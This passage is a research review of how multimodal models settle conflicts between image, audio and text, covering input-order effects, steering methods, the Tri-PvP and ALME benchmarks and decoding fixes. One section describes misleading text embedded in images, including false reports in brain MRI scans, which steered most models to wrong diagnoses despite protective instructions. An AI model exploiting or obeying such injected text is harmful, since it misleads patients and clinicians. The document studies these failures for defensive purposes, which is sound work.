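The weights from the blur and word-noise tests also worked for other kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out parts of the image and rewrote the passage so that it stayed fluent but supported its answer less and less. The earlier weights predicted the new scores about as well as freshly fitted ones, with R² at most 0.021 lower.

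It is less clear how far the rule reconciles the earlier studies, because Barua and colleagues didn't fit it to Hua and colleagues' captions or to CLEVR-Conflict. Qwen2.5-VL preferred images in CLEVR-Conflict and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but in Barua and colleagues' study its 3-billion-parameter version gives text more weight than images. Size may be part of the reason, since the 7-billion version weights the two about equally. The weights also vary between datasets, so they don't depend on the model alone.

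All the models were small and open, and even the larger versions tested had no more than 12 billion parameters. The measure compares the probabilities of two set answers, so it can't register a third answer or an abstention, although Deng and colleagues found third answers common when both sources were uncertain. When the models reasoned freely before choosing between the same two answers, their choice matched the sign of s_J in 75% to 82% of cases, excluding those where the order of the options changed the choice.

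### What happens when a channel is empty

If a channel supplies no evidence, its term in the sum is zero. This follows from the formula, though Barua and colleagues don't discuss it. The score doesn't show that the channel is missing. In the example above, the model's confidence rose from 60% to 92% as the image got worse, because the image supplied less evidence against the text. The arithmetic is correct, but a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether the image agreed with the text or was blank.

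Strong conflict between channels and a complete lack of evidence can also produce the same score. With e_T = 10 and e_V = −6, the example gives 0.6 × 10 − 1.0 × 6 = 0, and the score is also 0 when neither channel has any evidence. The model is at 50% in both cases, so a system that should report "these conflict" or "I have no evidence" needs more than this score.

A blank image may not be entirely neutral, either. With no image, the example's score is s_T = 4, or 98% for the text's answer. A blank image with e_V = 0 lowers that to 92%, because the text's weight of 0.6 still applies. A blank image's e_V may also be nonzero, since models that describe pictures they never received may answer as if they had evidence.

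When both the image and the text are weak evidence, the model falls back on its prior. Barua and colleagues measured this prior but didn't vary it independently of the evidence. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the prior favours a wrong answer. In one example, a model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach" for a picture in which women play soccer and men play volleyball. From the sentence alone, it may predict "volleyball". In all five models tested, the more strongly a model favoured a wrong word over the right one from the text alone, the less often it filled in the blank correctly when it also had the picture.

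Fang and colleagues argue that the prior can override evidence that a model has correctly recognised. When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong word, it still passed 92.9% of checks such as "Is soccer being played in the image?", where the right answer was always yes. But it passed only 16.1% of checks where the right answer was no, such as whether the women were playing volleyball. A tendency to answer yes could account for part of the difference.

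### The same evidence in another order

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, found that the order of the inputs matters a good deal, which the rule can't account for because a sum is the same in any order. They told models to answer from an attached picture or recording, then supplied the attachment and a false description, followed by the question. Only the order of the attachment and the description changed.

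When the attachment came last, the share of answers that matched it rose by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points across all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The largest increase, from 66.9% to 95.0%, was for the open model Idefics3 on one set of photographs. Half of the combinations used speech, so the effect isn't limited to images. When the description was unrelated to the question, order made little difference.

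Deng and colleagues had found the opposite, but their prompts put the task instructions and the warning about errors in the same block as the false text, so moving the text moved them too. Li and colleagues reproduced the result with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The share of answers that followed the image fell by 28.6 points when they moved the image to the end. When they kept the instructions and warning in place and moved only the evidence, putting the image last raised that share by 9.5 points.

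Explicitly telling models to prioritize the image in a conflict didn't remove the effect. With that instruction, the effect was 89% to 145% of its original size, depending on the model and dataset.

This complicates the weight ratios, because Barua and colleagues always put the image before the text. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on photographs from the same collection, which allows a rough comparison. In Li and colleagues' tests, putting the image last shifted the log-odds by 1.07 in its favour. The average image evidence in Barua and colleagues' data was −3.42, so the equivalent change in β_V is 1.07/3.42 = 0.31, which would raise it from 0.59 to 0.90. The ratio β_T/β_V would then fall from 1.45 to about 0.95. The prompts and scoring methods differed, so the exact figure means little, but much of this model's apparent bias towards text on photographs could come from putting the image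 first.

Fitting separate weights for each order might repair the rule. The weights would then describe the prompt as well as the model.

### The same words as text or as an image

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) changed only the format of a passage, giving it to models as text or as an image of that text. The passage contradicted an answer that the model had given from memory in all five attempts. The gap between formats is G = 100 × (r_I − r_T) / (r_I + r_T), where r_I and r_T are the rates at which a model follows the passage as an image and as text. A positive G means that the model follows the image more often.

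On ConflictQA, one of the two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage 2.5 times as often when it came as an image as when it came as text, a gap of +42.9 points. GPT-5.4's gap was +15.3 on ConflictQA and +3.8 on NQ-Swap, the other dataset. Most of the ten open models stayed within ten points of zero on both, and the two LLaVA models leaned towards text.

The format effect is compatible with the rule, because the rule uses the measured evidence from each channel and doesn't predict it from the words. An image of a passage supplies only as much evidence as the model can extract from it. In one test, Lee and colleagues resized and cut up the images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does. Its gap moved from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9, although nothing inside the model had changed. This is probably because the words became harder to read, but the researchers didn't test legibility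 separately. Preparing LLaVA's images the way Qwen does had little effect, so image preparation can't fully explain the difference between the two models.

Lee and colleagues also gave models a text passage and an image passage that supported different wrong answers. Reversing the order changed the preferred format for eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. They call the preferred format "essentially arbitrary". Yet 12 of these 14 reversals favoured whichever source came last, as in Li and colleagues' tests. Order also affected larger models than the ones Barua and colleagues used. On ConflictQA, GPT-5.4's gap rose from +1.8 with the image first to +63.4 with the image last.

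### Steering the preference

Telling a model to use both sources can make the imbalance worse. When Lee and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to consider text and images jointly, its gap rose from +1.8 to +71.3 in the setting where the image came first.

Several teams have instead changed the model's activations while it runs. The CLEVR-Conflict researchers added a fixed vector that could push a model towards either the image or the text without retraining. They also replaced the outputs of some layers where the answer becomes fixed, which flipped 73.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's text-following answers but only 23.4% of LLaVA-v1.6's. This difference suggests that the preference is spread more widely through LLaVA. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) reports that steering towards the more useful source improved performance on several tasks.

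The drawback of a fixed push is that it doesn't depend on which source the model should follow. As a simplification, suppose that it subtracts 1 from s_J. In the invented example, the score falls from 0.4 to −0.6, so the model now follows the image. If the image is blank, the score falls from 2.4 to 1.4, so the model becomes less confident in the text, which is the only evidence it has.

Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the image came last, steering the model towards text reduced its preference for the image from +77.8 to +60.0. When the image came first, the model already preferred the text, and the same steering strengthened that preference from −38.6 to −87.0. Retraining on conflicting evidence didn't have this side effect, but it helped mainly when the image came last, where the gap fell from +73.8 to +52.0. With the image first, the gap barely changed,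 from −69.0 to −67.1.

Hua and colleagues found a more selective target in Qwen2.5-VL. Some attention heads always promote the picture's answer and some always promote the caption's, but others, called router heads, promote the answer from the source named in the question. Multiplying the output of one router head by ten improved accuracy on both picture and caption questions in nearly all of their datasets. This method depends on the user naming a source, which a question such as "What colour is the sky?" does not do.

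## Three channels, three answers: the Tri-PvP tests

In most image-text conflicts, the image shows one thing and the text states another. If a model answers from a photograph of a blue sky rather than a sentence saying the sky is gray, it may favor images over text, or it may favor what is shown over what is stated. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to separate these two preferences in omni-modal models.

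### Showing and stating

Piao and colleagues borrow two terms from the philosophy of knowledge. Perceptual evidence comes directly through the senses, while propositional evidence is a statement that can be true or false. An image or a sound can carry either kind:

| Channel | Perceptual | Propositional |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A photograph of a dog | A picture of the words "A dog is involved here" |
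| Audio | A recording of a bark | A synthetic voice speaking the same sentence |
| Text | None | The sentence as ordinary text |

Text has only one form, because typed words can describe a bark but can't let anyone hear it.

Earlier tests with three channels mixed perceptual evidence and statements unevenly across the channels. Their images were nearly always photographs, their audio was part recordings and part synthetic speech, and their text was always statements. A preference for vision in such a test could therefore be a preference for perceptual evidence.

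### Two thousand conflicts in four versions

Tri-PvP covers animals, emotions, environments and musical instruments, with 500 conflicts in each domain. In one conflict, the image supports "piano", the audio "flute" and the text "clarinet". Each conflict comes in four versions, which combine either a photograph or written words with either a recording or speech, for a total of 8,000 samples. The three answers stay the same across the versions, so any change in a model's choice comes from the form of the evidence.

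The questions avoid words like "see" and "hear", which could steer a model towards one channel. They are also open-ended, because a list of options that included "the sources conflict" would prompt the model to look for a conflict.

A judge model, GPT-5.4 nano, sorted the replies into eight categories. Three are for replies that match one channel, and three are for replies that match two. "Hallucination" covers replies that match none. "No bias" covers replies that point out the conflict, report all three channels without choosing, or decline to answer. The researchers consider "no bias" the right response, since nothing in the test gives a reason to trust one channel over another. They checked 800 of the judge's labels and agreed with 97.1%.

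### The image usually wins

The table gives the share of replies that followed only the image, then the share that followed only the audio. The inputs came in the order image, audio, text, except for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose figures are averages over all six orders.

| Model | Photo, recording | Photo, speech | Written words, recording | Written words, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.9% / 4.2% | 85.1% / 2.0% | 37.6% / 17.2% | 73.6% / 1.1% |
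| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 73.4% / 4.8% | 79.2% / 5.4% | 40.1% / 17.2% | 68.0% / 5.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 59.1% / 5.9% | 63.5% / 8.5% | 47.1% / 12.3% | 43.9% / 12.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.3% / 0.9% | 52.4% / 25.4% | 74.4% / 2.7% | 74.9% / 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 56.2% / 3.2% | 50.0% / 7.8% | 33.0% / 4.3% | 24.0% / 8.2% |

With the standard input order, following the image was the most common response in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and version. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5-Omni's results with written words as the image. Models followed audio least of the three channels in 18 of the 20 combinations, and both exceptions were Gemma 4's results with speech.

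In the last column, all three channels present their answers as statements, so a preference for perceptual evidence can't affect the results. Four of the five models still followed the image most. Gemini 3 Flash followed a picture of a sentence 73.6% of the time and an ordinary text sentence 4.6% of the time. The earlier tests did have a flaw, but it doesn't explain most of the visual preference.

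Form matters for some models. Qwen2.5-Omni's image preference fell from 49.7% to 12.7% when written words replaced the photograph, with the standard order and speech as the audio. Much of this drop came from a rise in "no bias" replies. Among replies that followed a single channel, the image's share fell from 76% to 58%, calculated from the averages over all orders.

Piao and colleagues conclude that most models favour perceptual evidence in images and propositional evidence in audio. The conclusion about images holds for every model except Gemma 4, which followed written words more often than photographs. The conclusion about audio is less secure. When the image was a photograph, using speech instead of a recording raised Gemma 4's audio preference from 0.9% to 25.4%, and it also raised Qwen2.5-Omni's. But the increases in MiniCPM were small, and Gemini 3 Flash followed speech less often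 than recordings with either kind of image.

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni both followed audio most often, 17.2% of the time, when a real recording competed with two written sentences. The recording was the only perceptual evidence in that test, so these two models may favour perceptual evidence whether it is a sound or an image.

### How often the models report the conflict

All five models gave the most "no bias" replies when every channel carried a sentence. The last three columns break those replies down, and they can add up to more than 100% because one reply can count in several columns.

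| Model | "No bias" replies | Name the conflict | List all three channels | Decline or ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60.1% | 76% | 72% | 84% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 13.6% | 48% | 32% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.6% | 61% | 84% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.2% | 22% | 71% | 26% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 1.5% | 20% | 97% | 0% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all replies that name the conflict, which is about 45% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 7% for MiniCPM and Gemini 3 Flash, and under 2% for the other two. With photographs and recordings, "no bias" replies were rarer, at 0.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.1% for Qwen3-Omni. This may be because three similar sentences are easier to compare than a photograph, a noise and a sentence.

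The three models with the lowest rates in the table all reasoned before answering, and the other two did not. Al Nazi and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning, and also found that reasoning made it abstain less. The models in the table differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

### The same preference in a multiple-choice test

In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in most of the ten omni-modal models they tested. They combined an image, a sound and a sentence from three different categories, such as animals and vehicles, and asked, "Which option best describes what this example is mainly about?" Each of the three options matched a different channel, so none let the model report the conflict.

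Eight models chose the image's answer more than half the time, including Gemini 3 Flash at 82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72%. Qwen3-Omni-30B and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 each chose the text's answer 52% of the time. Every model chose the audio's answer less than 21% of the time.

This test has the flaw that Piao and colleagues describe, since its text states what its images and sounds show. But the text also had an advantage, because it almost repeated one of the options. For example, "The bird is squawking" appeared with the option "bird squawking". Tri-PvP's results with sentences in every channel make it more likely that these models really favour images.

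When Yan and colleagues used only two channels, all ten models favoured the image over text and text over audio. So adding audio switched Qwen3-Omni from favouring the image to favouring text. A fixed ranking of channels can't easily explain this switch. Adding up the evidence, as Barua and colleagues do for two answers, wouldn't explain it either if the audio supports only the third answer.

### Why models might neglect sound

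Piao and colleagues suspect that the difference between images and audio comes from how developers train the encoders. Vision encoders generally learn to capture what a picture shows. Many audio encoders first learn speech recognition, where the goal is to recover words. Such an encoder might capture the spoken sentence "A dog is involved here" clearly but capture a bark poorly.

The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and didn't compare models with different encoders. The hypothesis doesn't explain why Gemma 4 follows written words more than photographs, or why Gemini 3 Flash follows speech less than recordings. Vision encoders can also be quite sensitive to writing. *QuISE* (2026) cites 2021 work in which a misleading label overrode a picture's content in CLIP, one of the encoders Piao and colleagues give as an example.

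Selvakumar and colleagues point to a later stage of training. The audio-visual model they studied was developed from a vision-language model, and it still behaved much like that earlier model on audio. They infer that it had too little additional training on sound. If so, a better audio encoder might not help much, because the language model would still rely on the picture.

Some models may also be unable to identify the recordings. People checked that each one was unambiguous to a human listener, but in MMA-Bench, Qwen2.5-Omni named fewer than half the sounds correctly even with matching pictures. Testing each recording alone would help to distinguish a failure to recognise the sound from a low preference for sound.

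### The effect of input order

Piao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 4 with all six input orders. Qwen2.5-Omni followed each channel most often when that channel came last, just before the question. With sentences in every channel, it followed the image 12.2% of the time when the image came first and 44.0% when the image came last.

In the same version, Gemma 4, by contrast, followed the image 75.9% of the time when the image came first, 17.4% when it came in the middle and 46.1% when it came last. It followed the text more often than the image in two of the six orders, and in three of the six when the audio was a recording and the image was written words. When the image was a photograph, its position made much less difference.

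Piao and colleagues say their main findings hold when the inputs are reordered, and this is broadly true of the averages. But they tested the other three models only with the image first. Those models' preference for pictures of sentences could therefore come partly from position, as it does in Gemma 4.

Moving a real recording hardly changed how often Gemma 4 followed it. When the image was a photograph, the model followed the recording less than 1% of the time in every position. By contrast, when Li and colleagues tested how well models identified vocal sounds with false text and no picture, moving the audio after the text raised accuracy from 12.7% to 64.0%. The prompts differed, but the comparison suggests that a competing photograph may cancel the benefit of placing a recording late.

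### Early or late in the network?

To find out where the preference arises, Piao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 4 at the last token of the prompt, before the models had generated anything. For each layer, one classifier predicted whether the reply would follow the image, another whether it would follow the audio, and a third whether it would follow the text. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy:

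½ [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect "yes" and "no" predictions. Guessing gives 50%, no matter how rare one of the outcomes is.

Most classifiers exceeded 50% accuracy within the first two layers. For Qwen2.5-Omni with photographs, the image classifier's accuracy came close to its final level within a few layers and peaked at about 80%. For Gemma 4 with recordings, the audio classifier stayed near 50%, perhaps because the model almost never followed recordings.

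Yan and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B but concluded that the preference forms in the middle and late layers. Their classifiers chose among all three channels, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. For this model, accuracy rose from about 50% to about 90% between roughly 40% and 70% of the network's depth. They describe the early layers as near chance, although 50% is well above 33%.

The two results may therefore be compatible, with a weak signal in the early layers and a much stronger one in the later layers. The early signal may not be a preference, because if a model follows photographs of animals more often than photographs of faces, a classifier can beat chance just by detecting the topic. Neither team changed the activations to see whether the answers changed. Selvakumar and colleagues' experiment, which blocked attention to the video, is better evidence that the later layers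 matter, though it used a smaller Qwen model.

Yan and colleagues also used the late signal to detect when a misleading channel leads a model to report something wrongly. On POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a photograph, their classifier ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 94% of the time on average. On tests involving sound, the figure was between 72% and 89%.

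### Correcting towards audio and getting more text

Piao and colleagues tried to reduce Gemma 4's image preference with contrastive decoding, which changes a model's word scores as it generates a reply and needs no retraining. At each step, they ran the model once with all the inputs and once with only the audio and the question, then combined the scores:

z_cd = 1.5·z_audio − 0.5·z_full

This raises the scores of words that the audio supports and lowers the scores of words that the model favours when it has all the inputs. To prevent nonsense, the model can choose only words whose probability with all the inputs is more than a tenth of the top word's.

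Image preference fell in all four versions. With sentences in every channel, it fell from 74.9% to 38.8%, while "no bias" replies rose from 7.2% to 38.6%. With a photograph and a recording, image preference fell less, from 60.3% to 47.6%. Accuracy on OmniBench, a general test of image and sound understanding, dropped by one point.

Text preference rose in all four versions, by as much as 13.5 points. The replies that stopped following the image didn't switch to audio, and in the version with a photograph and speech, audio preference fell from 25.4% to 16.6%.

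A simplified example with invented scores suggests how boosting the audio could help the text. Suppose the next word must be an instrument:

| Word | Supported by | Score, all inputs | Score, audio only | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | Image | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Clarinet | Text | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Flute | Audio | 2 | 4 | 5 |

"Flute" has the highest combined score, but with all the inputs it is e^(2−5) ≈ 5% as likely as "piano", so the safeguard removes it. "Clarinet" is 14% as likely as "piano" and stays. The subtraction lowers "piano" more than "clarinet", so the model answers "clarinet". Piao and colleagues didn't test whether this is the cause, and they tried the method on only one model with one setting of the weights.

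### Words inside a picture

Tri-PvP never puts a photograph and a contradictory sentence in the same image. Other researchers have, and models often follow the words over the picture. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called SCAM, misleading words in a scene lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

*OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could detect tumours in 600 brain MRI studies. On unaltered scans, the models' median accuracy was 69%, and the median model correctly cleared 59% of the tumour-free scans. When the images contained a false written report, no model correctly cleared any of the tumour-free scans. The median success rate of this attack across the ten models was 97%.

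Text that human reviewers couldn't notice also misled the models, lowering median accuracy to 43%. Instructions meant to protect the models raised it only to 56%, and three models still reported a tumour in every healthy scan. None of the ten models had been validated for diagnosis, and they were poor at the task to begin with. Weak evidence from the scan may have made the models more likely to follow the text, as the additive account of preference would predict.

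A second model doesn't necessarily catch the error. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) describes earlier work on medical images in which adding a second instance as a supervisor didn't solve the problem for three of four models. The supervisor received the same image, so the same words could mislead it.

If a model relies mostly on one channel, anyone who can write to that channel can steer its answers. For a model that follows images, that could be someone who supplies a screenshot or puts a sign in front of a camera. Akbasli and colleagues recommend treating text inside medical images as untrusted, tracking where each image came from and requiring a person to verify the result.

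## Speech against a wrong transcript: the ALME tests

Telling a model to distrust a piece of text had little effect in most of the image tests. Speech allows a cleaner test, because a recording and its transcript can differ by a single word. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) built ALME (Audio-LLM Modality Evaluation), a set of 57,602 such conflicts, and told every model to answer from the recording.

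The recordings come from Common Voice, a public collection of short spoken sentences, and cover English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. In each transcript, Billa changed a number, an adjective or a time expression, or added or removed a "not". In one English item, the speaker says "his three daughters" and the transcript reads "his two daughters". The model has to choose whether there are "three" or "two" daughters. The prompt includes a warning that the transcript may contain errors and the instruction "Answer based on what you HEAR in the audio."

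The answer "three" follows the audio and "two" follows the text. Billa's main measure, the Text Dominance Ratio (TDR), is the share of valid answers that follow the text:

TDR = N_text / (N_text + N_audio)

If a model answers "two" here and follows the audio on four other items, its TDR is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. Since the prompt names the source to use, the ratio also measures how often the model fails to follow the instruction. A few failures may be due to flawed questions. Native speakers checked 40 items each in English, Japanese and Portuguese, and judged 90% to 97.5% of them valid.

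### Replacing the recording with its words

TDR was 16.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 23.2% for GPT-4o. To test whether these models follow instructions badly, Billa replaced each recording with a transcript from Whisper, a speech recogniser. The models then received two conflicting transcripts and the same cues about which to trust. Gemini's TDR fell to 1.6% and GPT-4o's to 0.9%, so both models can follow the instruction when both sources are text.

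The two conditions cover slightly different items, because for the text-only comparison Billa kept only the 53,747 in which Whisper got the key word right. The omitted items are probably harder to hear, but even if the models had followed the wrong transcript on all of them, their TDR on the remaining items would still be about 10.6% for Gemini and 17.7% for GPT-4o.

Mishearing alone can't explain either model's result, although it could account for more than half of GPT-4o's. With no transcript, Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 92.7%. Suppose every error was a wrong guess about speech the model couldn't make out, and that half of such guesses were right. Then Gemini couldn't make out 5.6% of the items and GPT-4o 14.6%. Even if the models followed the transcript on all of those items, that would leave 11 of Gemini's 16.6 points and about 9 of GPT-4o's 23.2 unexplained.

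Billa concludes that the models extract the words from speech but can't use them as easily as written words when the two conflict. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) found that speech models form a literal transcript in their internal activations and depend on it. This makes the difference in how easily they use spoken and written words more surprising.

Accuracy also can't rule out that a model chooses "three" correctly from the recording alone but with only a modest preference over "two". In the additive account that Barua and colleagues tested on images, a clear transcript would outweigh that preference even if the model treated both sources alike. Billa didn't measure how strongly the models preferred their audio-only answers.

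### Four models and eight languages

Billa also tested two small open models, Ultravox v0.6 and Qwen2-Audio-7B.

| Model | TDR, all languages | TDR, English | TDR, Chinese | Accuracy from audio alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 8.1% | 31.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 11.3% | 42.8% | 92.7% |
| Ultravox v0.6 | 48.8% | 39.2% | 57.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56.2% | 77.9% |

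Gemini and GPT-4o followed the wrong transcript almost four times as often in Chinese as in English. Mishearing explains little of this gap for Gemini, whose accuracy from audio alone was 96.2% in Chinese and 97.7% in English. The instruction wasn't harder to follow in Chinese either, because the TDR stayed below 2% in every language when both inputs were transcripts. A developer who tested only in English would badly underestimate how often these models follow a wrong transcript in Chinese.

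Qwen2-Audio shows the opposite pattern, but its results are noisier. It answered only 77.2% of the questions correctly from text alone, and it chose the second option 64% of the time.

Transcripts with an added "not", such as "Passengers cannot catch" for "Passengers can catch", misled the models most often. The TDR on these items was 29.2% for Gemini and 37.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 11.6% and 17.2% on items with a changed adjective.

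ALME always puts the transcript after the recording, which may raise some of these figures. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt part of ALME with synthetic speech and tried both orders, without telling the models which source to trust. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came last and 47–50% when the recording came last. Ultravox followed the text between 56% and 66% of the time in either order. No one has reported the same comparison for Gemini or GPT-4o.

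### The same recording without the text

ALME covers only spoken words. MCR-Bench, introduced in *When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), covers everyday sounds, vocal sounds such as coughs, and the emotion in a speaker's voice. It pairs each clip with a true, a false and an irrelevant description, and models are told that the description may be inaccurate. On questions about everyday sounds, Qwen2-Audio was right 87.5% of the time with no description and 1.5% with a false one. The most robust model, Audio Flamingo 2, fell from 68.0% to 35.3%.

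The researchers measured confidence in two models, and both were about as confident with false descriptions as with true ones. Weighting answers by confidence would therefore have done little to distinguish the two cases.

In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the false text by running five open models twice on each conflict, once with the recording and the text and once with the recording alone. For each run they computed a margin, the log-probability of the audio's answer minus that of the text's answer. If the margin is positive with the recording alone (M_A > 0) and negative when the text is added (M_J < 0), the text has reversed the model's preference. They call this a repairable arbitration reversal because the model had the right answer available.

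In one example, an alarm sounds continuously for 23 seconds, and the false description reads, "The sound is not constant." A model that answers "yes" to "Is the sound constant?" from the recording alone, but "no" when the description is added, can process the audio well enough to answer correctly.

The table gives averages over the five models, with 200 conflicts per task for each model.

| Task | Followed the false text | Right without the text | Preference reversed |
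|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds (MCR-Bench) | 81.8% | 85.0% | 69.3% |
| Vocal sounds (MCR-Bench) | 81.6% | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| Emotion in speech (MCR-Bench) | 92.0% | 48.9% | 56.6% |
| English speech (ALME) | 65.6% | 96.5% | 57.5% |

Overall, the false text reversed the models' preference in 64.1% of conflicts. The claim that the models process the audio well enough does not hold for emotion, where they were right less than half the time even without the false text.

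Gao and colleagues also copied internal vectors from the run without text into the run with it. Copying the vector at the last position before the answer restored the audio's answer in 81% of the reversals they tested, while copying the audio tokens' vectors restored none. They infer that the failure happens near the answer rather than in perception. The second result is less informative than it seems because the audio comes first in their example prompt, so the text can't affect the audio tokens' vectors, which are the same in both runs. Copying the last vector late in the network is also close to copying the answer itself. Comparing the answers with and without the text therefore gives better evidence.

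### Four ways to describe a transcript

Billa tried four wordings with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 14,369 English and Japanese items. The table gives the TDR for each.

| Label on the transcript | What the prompt adds | English | Japanese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May contain errors | Answer from what you hear | 8.1% | 30.2% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately corrupted | The transcript has been intentionally altered | 2.0% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
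| Unreliable, ignore | Completely ignore the transcript | 3.8% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| May contain errors | Transcribe what you hear, then answer from that | 19.2% | 47.4% | 33.0% |

The most effective wording contains only a statement about the transcript, with no command. Billa concludes that lowering a model's trust in the text works better than telling the model what to do. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two approaches, though, because the wording with the command to ignore the transcript also describes the transcript as unreliable.

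Some arithmetic shows why a statement could work better. Let r be the probability that the transcript supports the right one of the two answers. An ideal reasoner would then treat it as evidence of r to 1 − r for its own answer. Suppose the recording favours "three" by 3 to 1, and take these made-up values of r:

- If the transcript "may contain errors", r might be 0.8. The transcript favours "two" by 4 to 1, and the combined odds are 4 to 3 for "two".
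- If the model ignores the transcript, only the recording counts, and the odds are 3 to 1 for "three".
- If someone has "deliberately corrupted" the transcript, r might be 0.1. The transcript now favours "three" by 9 to 1, and the combined odds are 27 to 1 for "three".

Telling a model that the transcript is wrong makes the transcript evidence for the other answer, while telling it to ignore the transcript can at best remove the transcript's influence. With two choices, a model told that the transcript is wrong could answer correctly without the recording by picking the answer the transcript doesn't support. This wouldn't work for an open question, because ruling out "two" doesn't establish that the answer is "three". Billa reports no test in which the model was told the transcript was wrong but given no recording, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from using the audio.

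Billa suggests that transcribing first made things worse because it strengthened the model's reliance on text. Gemini may also have copied the wrong transcript it was given. Or it may not have transcribed anything before answering, since the standard system prompt allowed only a short structured reply that began with the answer. But *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026), which used no false transcripts, found that a separate transcription pass made Gemini 2.5 Flash's accounts more faithful on three of five recordings.

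Instructions had much less effect on the MCR-Bench tasks, where Gao and colleagues tried several on Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. Telling the models to prioritise the audio raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 15.0% to 21.7%, and telling them to ignore the text raised it only to 16.7%. The researchers never told the models that the text was false, and no one has tested Billa's best wording on these models.

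### When the transcript is right

A developer can truthfully call a transcript corrupted only if they know it is. In ordinary use, the transcript is sometimes wrong and sometimes more accurate than the recording. Suppose the speaker says "two daughters" and the transcript is right, but noise on the line makes the recording favour "three" by 2 to 1. With r at 0.8, the model still favours "two" by 4 to 2, but with r at 0.1 it favours "three" by 18 to 1. Billa reports the effect of the four wordings only on wrong transcripts, so how much distrusting correct ones reduces accuracy is unknown.

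Gao and colleagues measured the effect of always using a model's audio-only answer. Across three models and three tasks, which did not include emotion, this raised accuracy by 66.5 points when the text was false and lowered it by 13.3 points when the text was true. If a fraction p of the texts is false, the policy improves overall accuracy when 66.5p > 13.3(1 − p), or when more than about one text in six is false.

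That threshold depends heavily on how well the model recognizes the audio. On ALME's speech, the policy lost at most one point when the transcript was right, so it would help overall even if transcripts were rarely wrong. For Voxtral-Small on vocal sounds, the policy gained 53.5 points when the description was false and lost 45 when it was true, so nearly half the descriptions would have to be false for it to help overall.

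The researchers' own remedy, GACL, moves only part of the way towards the audio-only answer. It combines the scores from the two runs:

z = z_J + α(z_A − z_J)

Here z_J are the scores with the text and z_A are the scores without it. The weight α is zero if both runs give the same answer. Otherwise it increases with the gap between the top two audio-only scores, up to a limit of 1. If M_J is −2 and M_A is 3, the model switches to the audio-only answer once α exceeds 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4.

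On the same models and tasks, GACL gained 45.8 points with false text and lost 2.1 with true text, so it gives a net gain when more than about 4% of the texts are false. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on the ALME conflicts rose from 33.5% to 96.0%. The method needs access to the model's scores and a second run of the model, which nearly doubled the time per question in one test. It also assumes that the audio is the channel to trust, and if the model misrecognizes a spoken word with high confidence, its error will override a correct transcript.

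### Retraining the adapter or the language model

Billa also tried to change the preference by retraining parts of Ultravox. One version retrained only the adapter, the projection layer for audio. The other left the adapter unchanged and trained a LoRA correction to the language model. Half the training examples had wrong numbers or adjectives in the transcript, and half had correct transcripts. Billa then tested both versions on the other kinds of transcript change, negations and times.

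| Version | TDR | Accuracy from audio alone | Accuracy with a correct transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 49.4% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Adapter retrained | 75.9% | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| Language model retrained | 25.5% | 56.3% | 86.2% |

Training the adapter raised the TDR by 26.5 points, even though the audio was correct in every training conflict. Training the language model lowered it by 23.9 points. Billa takes this as evidence that the preference for text depends on how the language model resolves conflicts rather than on the audio input.

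The third column makes both results harder to interpret. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so neither version could understand much from a recording alone. A model that has lost nearly all its ability to understand speech will follow the transcript, and that may fully explain the adapter's result.

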